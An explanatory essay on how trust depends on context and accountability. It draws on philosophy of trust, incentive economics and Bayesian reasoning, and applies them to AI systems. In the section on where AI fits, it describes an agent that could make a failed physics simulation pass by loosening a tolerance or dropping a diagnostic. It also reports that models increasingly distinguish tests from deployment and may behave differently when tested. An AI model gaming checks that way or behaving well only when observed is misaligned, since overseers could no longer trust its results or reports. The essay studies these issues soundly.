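# How trust depends on context and accountability, in people and in AI systems

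## What the argument says, with everyday examples

Trust lets people depend on others without checking everything they do. Almost every kind of coordinated activity needs it, from business to scientific research, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. Philosophers have mostly studied trust between people, but artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now study it too, since people give AI systems work that nobody fully checks. The idea that trust is conditional recurs in both fields. We trust someone to do a certain thing in certain circumstances, which often include arrangements that hold the person accountable for the result. If so, a good record under such arrangements may be a poor guide to conduct or skill without them.

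Kearns (2022), in *Contextual Trust*, an undergraduate philosophy thesis at Stanford University, describes an English friend who learned to drive in the United States. The friend got his licence in a suburb near the university, so Kearns began lending him the car, sometimes without going along. Then the friend drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco and nearly hit oncoming traffic. Kearns now lets him drive alone around the neighbourhood but goes with him in the city to point out mistakes, and expects to relax this rule as the friend gets better at one-way streets and left turns. The friend had every reason to drive well in San Francisco, perhaps more than at home, but he lacked practice at a kind of driving he had never had to do in the suburb.

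In *AI and Trust*, a talk published in December 2023, the security expert Bruce Schneier recalls that taxi driving used to be one of the country's most dangerous jobs, and he credits Uber with changing that. Uber keeps driver and passenger under constant surveillance and both compete for star ratings, so each can be confident that the other will not cheat or attack. The passenger does not need to know anything about the driver's character. Schneier makes the same point about restaurants, where diners cannot judge the cooks but trust the health code that the cooks work under. He even thinks that a fast-food kitchen full of teenagers probably serves safer food than an expensive restaurant, because company systems guide everything the staff do. He gives no figures for this, and it may be wrong.

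Suppose the same Uber driver picks up a passenger late at night with the app switched off. He can drive as well as before, but if he overcharged or threatened the passenger, no log would show that the trip took place. Unlike Kearns's friend, for whom San Francisco was too hard, this driver is capable but unaccountable.

In practice, competence and accountability can both contribute to good conduct. A health code may work because cooks learn how to store raw chicken, because careless cooks are forced out of the trade, or because the remaining ones fear an inspection. A cook who moves to a kitchen that no inspector visits still has the training but no longer has an inspection to fear. How much of the good conduct continues there depends on which of these mattered.

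### The terms

*Reliance* is the broadest term. To rely on something is to plan on its happening, a definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* takes from the philosopher Richard Holton. We can plan on something even if we doubt it will happen. We rely on chairs to hold us and on the weather not to turn freezing within the hour.

*Trust* is reliance that accepts some risk without full checking. Philosophers dispute what else it requires, but they broadly agree that heavy checking eliminates it. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone trusts another person to drive straight home after work, then secretly follows the car all the way. By the end of the trip, no trust seems to remain. Buying extra insurance before lending a teenager the car, however, leaves the trust intact.

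On a strict reading of "trust", the Uber passenger may not trust the driver at all. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) describes a view on which the right word is "confidence", meaning reliance that rests on outside norms and mechanisms, such as professional certification and law, and involves no belief about the other person's motives. The argument below applies to reliance under either name.

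Trust is the attitude of the person doing the trusting, while *trustworthiness* is a quality of the person trusted, and either can exist without the other. A trustworthy person is in fact able and disposed to do what they are trusted to do, so there are two ways to fall short. In a *competence failure*, the person cannot do the task under the conditions at hand, as with the friend in San Francisco. In a *willingness failure*, the person could have done the task but was not disposed to, as with a driver who knows the shortest route but takes the longest one to raise the fare.

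The difference affects which remedy would work. Lessons would help the friend, but star ratings would not help a driver who does not recognise a one-way street. The difference also affects how far doubt should spread after a failure. D'Cruz (2020), in a chapter of *The Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy*, observes that distrust of someone's competence may stay within one area of expertise, and that whether distrust spreads seems to depend on its basis. Kearns kept lending the car for suburban trips after the near-crash, but he might well have stopped lending his friend anything if the friend had forged his licence.

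*Accountability* is an arrangement under which an act can be traced to an actor, reviewed, and followed by consequences the actor could foresee. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes accountability in similar terms, as making the use of authority attributable, reviewable and consequential for the person who uses it. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) takes as standard a similar definition by the political scientist Mark Bovens: an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

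The word "foresee" is important in the definition because a penalty that nobody expected, even if it is fair, cannot have shaped the act it punishes. DeBardeleben also emphasizes that a person with delegated authority acts knowing that their present conduct may affect what they will be allowed to do later.

The glossary in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) covers the four AI terms defined here. An *AI model* is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as predictions or text. Most models today have learned to do this from data. An *AI agent* is an AI model that takes actions with tools, such as running code or creating files, to pursue a goal with little or no human oversight. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI models. *Deployment* is the real use of an AI system (a model together with parts such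 as a chat interface), as opposed to testing.

The same glossary defines capabilities as what a person or system can do "in specific conditions", and reliability as consistent performance under the conditions a system was designed for. By these definitions, something can be reliable only under particular conditions.

Unlike competence failures, willingness failures in AI need special explanation, because it is far from obvious that a model wills anything. The usual substitute for willingness is *alignment*, which Bengio and colleagues define as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. A model that could have answered correctly but was disposed to do something else has failed in alignment, whatever is going on inside it. Manzini and colleagues hold that justified trust in AI assistants depends on the competence and alignment of both the assistants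 and the companies behind them. Schneier's list of ways trust in AI can go wrong divides the same way. Some users believe that an AI system can do something it cannot. Others get a hotel recommendation influenced by a payment from the hotel to the system's owner, although the system could have made an honest one.

### The argument in steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. Trust has the form "A trusts B to do X under conditions C".
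2. C includes whatever makes B answerable for doing X.
3. B's track record at X came about under some particular C.
4. The record therefore supports relying on B under other conditions only if what produced the good performance is still there.
5. AI systems have mostly shown that they work under test conditions.
6. Their test results therefore support relying on them in deployment only as far as what produced those results is present in deployment too.

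The first step is nearly self-evident. You might trust a neighbour to water your plants and not to look after your daughter, so the task belongs in the formula along with the two people. Kearns makes the case for adding conditions with an ornate tea kettle. I trust you to carry it to the dining room, and I stop trusting you to carry it there once several small, excited cousins are running about at knee height, though your goodwill is the same and so is the task. (Whether conditions belong in the definition of trust or only among the reasons for it is in dispute, and nothing here depends on the answer.)

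Kearns's notion of context needs one change for the later steps. Kearns wants to describe when people do trust, so the context includes only facts about the truster and the truster's beliefs about the other person, that person's history and the task. It leaves out circumstances the truster is unaware of. But the one-way street in San Francisco mattered whether or not Kearns had thought about it. To ask when trust is a good idea, we have to consider the actual circumstances, including how hard the task is, who is watching and the consequences of failure.

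Step 3 is true by definition, since everything people have done took place under some conditions. People forget this because summaries of a record usually leave the conditions out. Kearns remarks that a surgeon with a thousand successful operations should typically be more trustworthy than a novice. We cannot tell from that number alone how difficult the operations were or who else was in the room.

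Step 2 combines an obvious claim, that people often work under arrangements that hold them accountable, with a doubtful one, that these arrangements change how they behave. DeBardeleben notes that confidence in a physician is partly confidence in the profession and the hospital, both backed by law, and that confidence in a pilot depends on the system that trains pilots and investigates incidents. But perhaps physicians and pilots would behave the same way without these arrangements, and most Uber drivers would be just as polite and honest with the app off. Schneier lists four things that induce people to behave in a trustworthy way: morals, reputation, laws and security technologies. If morals have most of the effect, removing the other three would change little.

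Even a thousand rated rides can't show whether a driver is courteous by habit or for the ratings, because the record would look the same either way. To find out, researchers need experiments that vary accountability while holding everything else fixed, or field studies of places where events have done the same. The argument depends heavily on the results. If accountability made no difference to behaviour, step 2 would still be true as a description, but nobody would have a reason to care about it.

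Step 4 is close to a logical inference, but it needs two qualifications. First, a substitute can replace a missing cause. A driver who leaves Uber to run the only taxi in a village loses his ratings, but he gains neighbours who will hear about it if he cheats. Second, good performance usually has several causes, and some of them still operate in new conditions. The friend could presumably steer and brake in San Francisco as well as in the suburb, so his suburban record was still worth something. Kearns's mistake was to give it the same weight as before. We have to calculate how much less a record should count when conditions change, and the answer depends on how likely each explanation of the good performance was to begin with.

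Step 4 concerns only the conditions that affect performance. This answers a sceptic who objects that, since no two occasions are exactly alike, step 4 would mean nobody could rely on anybody. In Kearns's account, even the colour of B's shirt is part of the context if A's trust happens to depend on it. For step 4, the colour counts only if it affects how well B does the job. The argument doesn't identify which conditions affect performance, so we have to find that out case by case.

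### Where AI fits in

Step 5 is a claim about the current evidence, and it is only partly true. Developers and outside researchers do test AI models heavily before release, but Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, lists among its priorities for AI agents benchmarks that close the gap between evaluated and real-world reliability.

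Yet AI systems also have a record in deployment. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI in daily life when Bengio and colleagues wrote. Users have plenty of experience to go on for tasks like drafting a letter or explaining a spreadsheet formula. Step 5 is strongest when someone gives a system new tools, harder work or less supervision than it has had so far. Step 3 also applies to records from deployment, so if a person read every answer before acting on it, the record covers the system and its reader together.

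Accountability is hard to extend from people to AI systems. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could make the run finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or by dropping the diagnostic that would have revealed a physical problem. A scientist who knowingly did this would risk their future at the laboratory, but the agent has no career or professional standing to lose. Engineers may alter it or shut it down afterwards, but DeBardeleben considers that repair and says the prospect of it did not restrain the agent when it chose the action. Nguyen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They argue that accountability is a status institutions give to those they expect to justify their conduct and face consequences, and that nobody can sue or imprison a model. DeBardeleben concludes that usually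 giving acceptable answers in evaluation is not enough to make a system trustworthy.

The same facts could also support a nearly opposite conclusion. If fear of consequences played no part in a model's good behaviour during tests, then removing the consequences changes nothing, and in this respect the model's record should carry over better than the Uber driver's. This is a fair point, and DeBardeleben's argument does not exclude it, but how reassuring it is depends on what did produce the good behaviour. Part of the cause may be the people who chose the tasks and corrected errors during testing, and who may be absent later. Another part may be the test itself. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its record depends on being tested, much as the driver's may depend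 on the app, even though nobody has threatened the model.

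## How philosophers connect trust with accountability

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon predicts that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, both would steal and kill as they pleased. On this view, people behave justly only because others can see and punish them.

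Glaucon is repeating a common opinion that he hopes Socrates will refute. Socrates answers that justice is a good order of the soul, so a just man harms himself by acting unjustly even if nobody finds out. If that is true, the just man has a reason to behave well while the ring makes him invisible, but other people still cannot tell that he is just. Glaucon had already said that a perfectly unjust man would have an excellent reputation, because nobody would catch him.

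Modern philosophers disagree about how much motive matters to trustworthiness. Some would call an Uber driver trustworthy if he behaves well to get good ratings. Others would call him merely reliable, and only while passengers can rate him.

### What makes someone trustworthy

Russell Hardin thought self-interest could be enough to make someone trustworthy. On his theory of "encapsulated interest", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, B is trustworthy to A when B wants their relationship to continue and therefore counts A's interests among B's own. A garage that depends on repeat customers has this kind of reason to fix your brakes properly. The theory suits dealings between people who know little about each other beyond what each stands to gain. It also implies that trustworthiness can end. If the garage learns that a customer is moving abroad next week, it no longer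 has this reason to look after her.

The encyclopedia's objection to Hardin's theory uses the example of a sexist employer who treats the women who work for him reasonably well, but only because he wants to keep them around so that he can daydream about having sex with them. He wants the relationship to last and takes on enough of their interests to make it last, so Hardin's theory seems to count him as trustworthy. The women would disagree if they knew why he employed them. According to the objection, Hardin has therefore described reliability but not trust.

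A defender of Hardin could reply that we trust people with particular things, and that this employer is trustworthy about wages but untrustworthy about respect. That seems right but incomplete. The women might well stop trusting him about wages too, since his reason for treating them fairly could disappear as soon as his tastes changed.

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier distinguishes trust from reliance by the motive we depend on. We trust people when we depend on their goodwill, and not just on their habits or fear. The sign of trust is that the other person can betray us or let us down. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have let them down. Baier also imagines a shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers who keep buying there may count on the new security guards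 to frighten off poisoners, which is reliance on their fellow shoppers' fear. They rely on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits, but they may also trust him not to want them harmed.

Goodwill is an attractive answer to Glaucon because it doesn't depend on being seen. But C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* recounts Onora O'Neill's counterexample that you can trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting goodwill from her. Karen Jones, who at first defended a version of Baier's theory, proposed stretching "goodwill" to include conscientiousness, which would cover the doctor. She later gave this up because goodwill in such a broad sense just means having some positive motive.

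For Katherine Hawley, to trust someone is to believe that they have a commitment and to rely on them to meet it, whatever their motive. In an example of hers that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, you regularly bring too much lunch to work and I eat what is left over. I rely on you but do not trust you, because you never committed to feeding me. But if we often eat together, and you tell me what you plan to bring tomorrow and I say how much I am looking forward to it, I may reasonably feel betrayed when you turn up with nothing. Margaret Urban Walker also sets motives aside, and even lists fear of penalties among the motives that a trustworthy person may have. So for both, the driver who is polite for the sake of his ratings can be perfectly trustworthy.

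Andrew Kirton objects to Hawley's theory with the case of an enlisted sailor whose ship had sunk. The officers were relatively safe on lifeboats while the enlisted men struggled in the water, and the sailor trusted the navy rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first. They followed it, he nearly drowned, and he felt betrayed, even though he had trusted them to break a commitment. Hawley allows commitments to be implicit and to come from roles, so she could reply that rescuers also have a commitment to reach the people in most danger, and that the sailor was counting on that one. This reply works, but if we can always find a suitable commitment after the fact, the theory won't help us much to predict what anyone will do.

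Nguyen's own proposal is that one form of trust, among several, is relying on something while putting the question of its reliability out of mind. People can trust a climbing rope or the ground in this way. Nguyen quotes a trail-running manual that warns runners not to trust stiles and wooden bridges. Runners may have to step on them anyway, so the advice is to rely on them while paying attention. People say they feel betrayed when a rope snaps or their memory fails, and Nguyen thinks this is because they had made the rope or the memory part of how they think and act. He thinks limited creatures need this kind of trust because they don't have time to question everything.

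Kearns objects to the theory that trust is an unquestioning attitude, because such an attitude can come from fear. An aide to a despot may fully accept that the ruler will invade a neighbouring country, and may have learned under torture never to question it. It sounds wrong to say that he trusts the ruler to invade, since he dreads the invasion. To exclude this case, Kearns adds that someone who trusts another person to do something must also want that person to do it, as a means to one of the truster's own ends.

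Another problem is harder to repair. On Nguyen's account, trust consists partly in not asking whether the thing trusted will hold, so it can easily outlast the conditions that justified it. Someone who has stopped asking whether a rope will hold has usually also stopped asking whether it has changed. Nguyen does recognize that ropes change. He says that climbers deciding about an old rope care about its history of use and abuse, not the manufacturer's intentions.

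### Does monitoring replace trust?

Many writers on trust would object to the idea that it depends on whatever makes the other person answerable. In *Trust as a Commodity* (1988), the economist Partha Dasgupta tied trust to situations where we must act before we can monitor what others do. In her Tanner Lectures of 1991, Baier called trust an alternative to vigilance and to reliance on the threat of sanctions. She described a wife who controls the money and has reliable spies, so her husband does not dare to stray. The wife can count on his fidelity, but she doesn't trust him. Baier thinks that discovering someone did what we trusted them to do only because they feared being caught would be reason enough to stop trusting them. On this view, accountability replaces trust and cannot be one of its conditions.

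The objection is strongest against supervision during the work. Baier holds that trusting people means giving them discretion, because looking after someone's good takes judgement. A husband who has told his bank to send his wife the same flowers every birthday is perfectly predictable, but she could only say with some irony that she trusts him to remember. Constant supervision would leave him as little room for judgement as the standing order does.

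However, accountability as defined earlier mostly comes after the act. Dasgupta's condition is about timing, and A can still look into B's actions afterwards. Dasgupta (2012) later asked in what contexts people who have agreed on a joint plan can believe one another's promises, a question that makes sense only if credibility depends partly on circumstances. Baier says that to trust is "to delay the accounting for a while", so the trusted person must still give an account later. According to *Baier's Hume*, a book chapter on her philosophy, she also recognised that trust can go wrong in two opposite ways, when people check constantly or when they refuse to check anything for fear of giving offence.

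Her point about sanctions still holds despite this reply. A person who behaves well only because of the coming review is still acting out of fear, even if nobody watches them in the meantime. But most people have more than one motive, as Baier's shopkeeper illustrates, and calling a passenger's attitude "reliance" instead of "trust" doesn't tell us how much of the driver's good conduct depends on the ratings.

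Sanctions also require trust in whoever imposes them. *Baier's Hume* explains Baier's view that demanding that people meet their obligations, and perhaps punishing them when they do not, means trusting someone with considerable power over others. For example, an Uber passenger who knows nothing about the driver still has to trust Uber to keep honest records and act on complaints.

### When accountability does harm

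Even if accountability is compatible with trust, it may make people less trustworthy. *On Trust*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, describes trusting someone's word as an implicit contract in which I believe what you tell me and will punish you somehow if it turns out to be false. The essay gives several reasons why such contracts fail. One is that the speaker may be incompetent. The writer's mother, for example, repeats a lot of what she reads in the news, and no threat of punishment would make her a better judge of it. Another is that people often don't know they have entered the contract, and become much less confident of a claim when offered a bet on it. The contract also gives speakers a reason to hide their mistakes or avoid discovering them.

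In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, O'Neill argued more broadly that the targets, audits and league tables then spreading through British public services were damaging the professions they were meant to improve. In theory, teachers, doctors and police officers answered to the public, but in practice they answered to regulators and funders, and they spent time keeping records to protect themselves against complaints. The indicators were often chosen because they were easy to measure. A school has a reason to use an examination board that sets easier papers, even if the syllabus is worse, and a hospital has a reason to concentrate on the procedures that shorten its waiting list fastest, whatever the medical priorities are.

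These examples don't show how common the damage was, though laboratory experiments have also found cases where control reduces effort. They also add to the problem of track records. The school's grades did rise, but the rise partly reflected skill at choosing an examination board. A record made under bad accountability may therefore be poor evidence even about the conditions in which people made it.

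O'Neill called for "intelligent" accountability, in which professionals have some room to govern themselves and give an account of their work to people with the time and experience to judge it.

Schneier's talk offers an answer to the view that rules and monitoring crowd out genuine trust. He distinguishes interpersonal trust, which rests on knowing someone's character and intentions, from social trust, which is confidence that strangers will behave predictably because laws and security technologies make them. Social trust allows a city of millions to function, and he doesn't treat it as an inferior substitute for interpersonal trust. This is a good reply to Baier, who can reserve the word "trust" for goodwill and still accept that people need the other kind of confidence. It is a weaker reply to O'Neill, because rules can make people confident without giving them good reason to be. Diners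 can have confidence in a health code because keeping chicken cold makes food safer. If inspectors counted forms instead, diners would be just as confident but with much less reason.

So it matters who judges, and what they judge. In *Integrity and accountability are core parts of rationality*, Oliver Habryka (2019) draws on his experience of running organisations, including LessWrong. He defines integrity as acting in accordance with your stated beliefs, and sees accountability as a way of checking that you do. He advises against trying to be accountable to "the public". A very large audience can hold you only to simple principles that everyone shares, and some of its members will misunderstand whatever you say. An organisation responds by saying less, which leads to more misunderstanding, until everything it publishes goes through a public relations department. A very small audience of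 people who think as you do may miss your inconsistencies. He prefers a small group that examines your actions closely, in a way outsiders can see, as auditors and charity boards are supposed to do.

Habryka also thinks accountability affects what people know. In his view, whether someone is right about a subject depends largely on whether they gain income and standing by being accurate about it. A person can be very accurate in one area and badly wrong in others where the incentives are worse. He adds that accuracy in one area still strongly predicts accuracy in another, partly because general ability carries over.

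If he is right, accountability can produce competence that outlasts it, as with the cook's training, but perhaps not forever. A weather forecaster who has been scored every day for twenty years may get worse once the scoring stops, because she can no longer see when her accuracy is slipping.

Habryka's evidence is his own experience, and he admits that people who are punished for inconsistency will cling to old principles when they ought to change their minds. A sceptic could add a worry closer to Glaucon's, that some people don't have settled beliefs to be consistent with, and accountability may only teach them to look consistent when someone is checking.

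### Three terms or four

Hardin treats trust as a relation with three terms, as in "A trusts B to do X". Most philosophers do the same, though some think the two-term form, "A trusts B", is more basic. An infant, for example, trusts its mother with no particular task in mind. Kearns adds the context C as a fourth term, to allow for cases like the learner driver's.

The obvious objection is that the description of the action could include the context. If I trust a friend to drive, but not in the city at night, I could count driving in the city at night as a different action, which I don't trust him to do. Three terms would then be enough, without a separate one for context.

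Kearns calls this objection tricky and gives two replies. The first is that some of the context doesn't belong in a description of what B does. If my trust in your driving depends on a rumour I've heard about you, it would be very odd to say that you are performing the action of driving-while-I-believe-the-rumour. The second reply is practical. We can keep adding detail to an action forever, for example by expanding "Brutus killed Caesar" to "Brutus killed Caesar in Pompey's theatre with a knife", so a separate term for context is easier to manage.

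The reply about beliefs works for Kearns's own, narrower notion of context, but not if C means the actual circumstances. "Driving a passenger with the app off" is a natural description of something a driver does. The objection therefore seems to succeed as a matter of logic, and anyone who prefers three terms can rewrite every four-term statement.

The fourth term is still worth keeping. If each change of conditions creates a new action, then the Uber driver has no record of driving with the app off, because his thousand rated rides belong to a different task. We would have to start from nothing or ask how similar the two tasks are, which means comparing the conditions anyway. Keeping X fixed and letting C vary lets us make that comparison directly.

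### Trusting AI, or only relying on it

Jones wrote that we can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial", which have wills and so could have goodwill. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI*, calls such theories agent-centred. On these theories, if you say you trust your robot vacuum cleaner, you are either speaking metaphorically or mistaken about the machine. Nguyen's theory doesn't restrict trust to agents, since you can stop questioning a robot as easily as you can stop questioning a rope.

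Kearns defends the wider view with an example. A Tesla with a tinted windscreen is waiting opposite you at a junction with its right indicator on. You drive straight ahead, trusting it to turn. You cannot tell whether a person or the car's Autopilot software is in control, and you would behave the same way in either case. Kearns thinks it would be strange if your attitude were trust in one case and mere reliance in the other. Defenders of the agent-centred view can answer that you probably assumed there was a driver, and that trust is often based on a false assumption, as when people trust impostors.

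The philosopher Philip Nickel takes a position in between. As Viehoff explains it, a doctor who gives a diagnostic system discretion over something important, and expects it to do its job, really does trust the system. But if it fails, the blame goes to its designers. This fits how people talk about medical equipment, and it keeps accountability with someone who can answer for the result.

The European Union's expert group on AI helped to popularise the phrase "trustworthy AI" in its ethics guidelines. Critics of the phrase argue that if trust is an unquestioning attitude, it is irresponsible to encourage it, because nobody who decides how to use or regulate AI systems has any right to stop questioning them. If trust instead requires goodwill, or a willingness to trust in return, they argue that the goal of trustworthy AI is incoherent, because AI systems have neither.

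Even if "trustworthy" means only that a system's answers give us good reason to believe them, critics argue that we cannot measure this by counting errors alone, because a count leaves out what the errors are like. Suppose an oncologist is right in 950 cases out of 1,000 and an AI system is right in 990, and they disagree about whether a patient can have chemotherapy. The system has the better score, but that would not settle whom to believe if the oncologist's fifty mistakes were mostly close calls and the system's ten included several absurd and dangerous ones. Image classifiers have made mistakes that no sane person would make. One labelled a photograph of a panda a gibbon, with 99 per cent confidence, after researchers had altered the picture almost imperceptibly to fool it.

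This is a good argument for recording how serious a system's errors are and when they happen. Measurement can still work, since testers can count dangerous errors separately and include altered pictures in the test. The claim that unquestioning trust is irresponsible also needs a limit. A regulator should keep questioning a medical system, but a patient may reasonably stop if the regulator is doing its job. The critics accept something close to this. They want most people to be able to trust the institutions that manage AI, but they object to trusting the technology itself.

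Viehoff thinks that either concept would work if everyone knowingly used the same one. In practice people mix them, and he points out a drawback of the narrow concept that its defenders have overlooked. If AI systems are not the kind of thing we can trust, they are not the kind of thing we can distrust either. A job applicant who says that she distrusts a screening program would be mistaken about what sort of thing it is. She could still call the program unreliable and say that she distrusts the company behind it. That covers most of her complaint, but it requires her to know which company that is and what it did.

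If the agent-centred philosophers are right, buyers of an AI system should trust only the people who make and run it, and ask who will answer for any harm. They should assess the system itself as an engineer assesses a bridge, by finding out what loads it has carried and how it failed. Designers should also be careful about making it sound like a friend, since Schneier expects people to mistake AI services for friends and companies to exploit the mistake.

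If Nguyen is right, people already trust these systems whenever they stop checking them, and telling them to use a different word won't change that. Designers then need to get people to start checking again at the right moment. For example, a diagnostic system might warn a radiologist that an image comes from a type of scanner it wasn't tested on.

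## When a good record carries over to new conditions: a simple model

A radiologist who learns that a scan came from an untested type of scanner has to decide how much to rely on the diagnostic system's record with other scanners. Kearns faced the same problem with the friend in San Francisco, and so does a passenger whose Uber driver has switched off the app. The answer depends on why the record was good. A simple model can separate the effects of incentives, character and skill. Its numbers are illustrative except where they come from a named study.

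### Incentives

Suppose a garage owner can fit cheap brake pads while charging for good ones, and gains an amount g by doing so. The customer finds out with probability p, and the owner then loses L. If he cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, he stays honest when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

pL ≥ g

This model simplifies the theory in Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, which treats crime as an ordinary economic choice. A person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from using his time and resources in other ways. On this view, some people become criminals because their "benefits and costs differ" from other people's, not because their basic motivation does. If deterrence were the only aim, society could raise the chance of conviction close to 1, set punishments above the gain from crime, and reduce offences almost at will.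 Becker thinks it should usually stop short of this because police, courts and prisons are expensive.

In the formula, doubling the penalty deters as much as doubling the chance of discovery. People with judicial experience tend to think that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. In Becker's theory, that is true only if offenders like taking risks, which they may well do.

In this model, p is the chance of discovery as the owner sees it when he chooses the pads, because only consequences he foresees can affect his choice.

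For a garage, L is often lost business and not a fine. Suppose honest work for this customer earns the owner a profit of V at each visit. Let the discount factor δ be the value today of £1 of profit at the next visit. It is below 1 because the customer may move away, and because most people prefer to have money sooner. If the customer finds out and never returns, the owner loses δV from the next visit, δ²V from the one after that, and so on, which adds up to

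L = δV / (1 − δ)

With V = £20 and δ = 0.9, L is £180. If the owner gains £100 by cheating and the customer always finds out, he stays honest. If the customer finds out only half the time, his expected loss falls to £90, so he cheats. His character hasn't changed, and he may have had a perfect record until then. The table shows other changes in conditions that can have the same effect.

| Conditions | g | p | V | δ | pL | What the owner does |
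|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer always finds out | £100 | 1 | £20 | 0.9 | £180 | Stays honest |
| The customer finds out half the time | £100 | 0.5 | £20 | 0.9 | £90 | Cheats |
| The customer is more likely to move away | £100 | 1 | £20 | 0.8 | £80 | Cheats |
| Competition cuts the profit on each visit | £100 | 1 | £5 | 0.9 | £45 | Cheats |
| The gain from cheating doubles | £200 | 1 | £20 | 0.9 | £180 | Cheats |

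The row about competition reflects the main result of Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. They asked when firms will keep promises about quality that no court enforces. They assumed that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, and that a customer who has been cheated immediately tells all the others. Even then, if competition pushes the price down until it only just covers costs, a firm has no future profit to lose and does better by cheating. Customers therefore have to pay a premium, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money", and its discounted value must exceed the one-time gain from cheating. In the garage example, V has to be at least £11 or so if customers always find out, and £22 if they find out half the time.

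So a firm with a well-known brand and a reputation for keeping its promises may still break one when that becomes profitable. A firm can reassure customers by spending money it could never recover if they left, for example on an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit the shop, because this shows them how much it stands to lose.

If both sides know which sale will be the last, no premium can keep the firm honest in that sale. Customers who realise this will pay only for the lowest quality in it, so the firm has nothing to lose by cheating in the sale before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier sale, back to the first. Klein and Leffler note that the premium can still work if customers know that the firm will close some day but don't know when.

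A purely self-interested owner's record is therefore almost irrelevant, because anyone who knows g, p, V and δ under the new conditions can predict his behavior without looking at his past.

The repeat-business condition fits a company that sells an AI system better than it fits the system itself. If DeBardeleben is right that an AI agent has no standing to lose, the agent's V is zero. The company has future sales to protect, but protecting them gives it no reason to fix faults that customers are unlikely to notice.

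### When only part of the work counts

Most jobs have several parts, and p can be high for some of them and close to zero for others. In such jobs, incentive pay makes people work harder but also shifts their attention from one duty to another, as Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Paying factory workers by the piece may lead them to produce more at the expense of quality. If the employer then checks quality, the workers may neglect or abuse the machines.

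Their clearest example is a contractor who remodels a house. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his care or courtesy. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that he is willing to work, say, 40 hours without any incentive and doesn't mind how he divides them. On a fixed wage he will do as the homeowner asks, and might spend 30 hours on careful work and 10 on keeping to the schedule. Suppose she then offers a bonus for finishing on time. However small the bonus is, an hour spent on speed earns him more than an hour spent on care, so he spends all his time on speed. If the job is worthless without care, she should pay a fixed wage and no bonus.

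Real contractors would presumably respond less drastically, because most take some pride in their work. But the model could explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial buildings are more standardised, so buyers can specify and check quality as well as completion time.

The contractor's record of finishing on time while he was earning bonuses is poor evidence of how careful he is. He may even work more carefully for a client who offers no bonus, because removing accountability for one part of a job can improve the rest.

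### Telling two kinds of people apart

A record becomes useful when people differ in ways that we can't see. Suppose a shop is hiring cashiers. Half of the candidates are always honest, and the other half are opportunists who steal only when they think nobody will know. The manager puts one candidate on the till for 100 shifts under a visible camera, and the money is always right. Either type of cashier would certainly produce this record, so the chance that she has hired an honest person is still 50 per cent.

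Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, makes this exact. The odds that the cashier is honest after seeing the evidence are the odds before, multiplied by

(probability of the evidence if honest) ÷ (probability of the evidence if an opportunist)

For the shifts on camera, both probabilities are 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 1 no matter how many such shifts we observe.

The manager now announces that the camera is broken but secretly counts the till after each shift. Suppose opportunists steal on 20 per cent of the shifts they believe are unwatched. The chance that an opportunist works ten of these shifts without stealing is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. A single theft would show that the cashier is not honest. If the till is right all ten times, the odds that he is honest become 1 ÷ 0.107, or about 9.3 to 1, which is a 90 per cent chance.

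The shifts on camera still had some use, because they would almost certainly have exposed any candidate who would steal even in plain view. A clean record counts against every explanation that predicts failures under the conditions in which the record was made, and leaves the relative odds of the other explanations unchanged.

How much the manager should worry about unwatched shifts therefore depends on what she believed at the start. If half of all candidates are opportunists, then after 100 clean shifts on camera she should expect theft on 10 per cent of unwatched shifts. If only a tenth are opportunists, she should expect theft on 2 per cent, and she might reasonably hand over the keys. But her confidence would come from what she knows about people in general, not from the 100 shifts.

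The secret counts are also weaker evidence if the cashier suspects them. If the cashier suspects a count on a random half of the ten shifts, an opportunist steals on only 10 per cent of the shifts overall, and ten clean shifts raise the chance that the cashier is honest to just 74 per cent. Rare misbehaviour is even harder to rule out. If opportunists steal on only 1 per cent of unwatched shifts, ten clean shifts raise the chance of honesty from 50 to about 52 per cent, and the manager would need 219 to reach 90 per cent.

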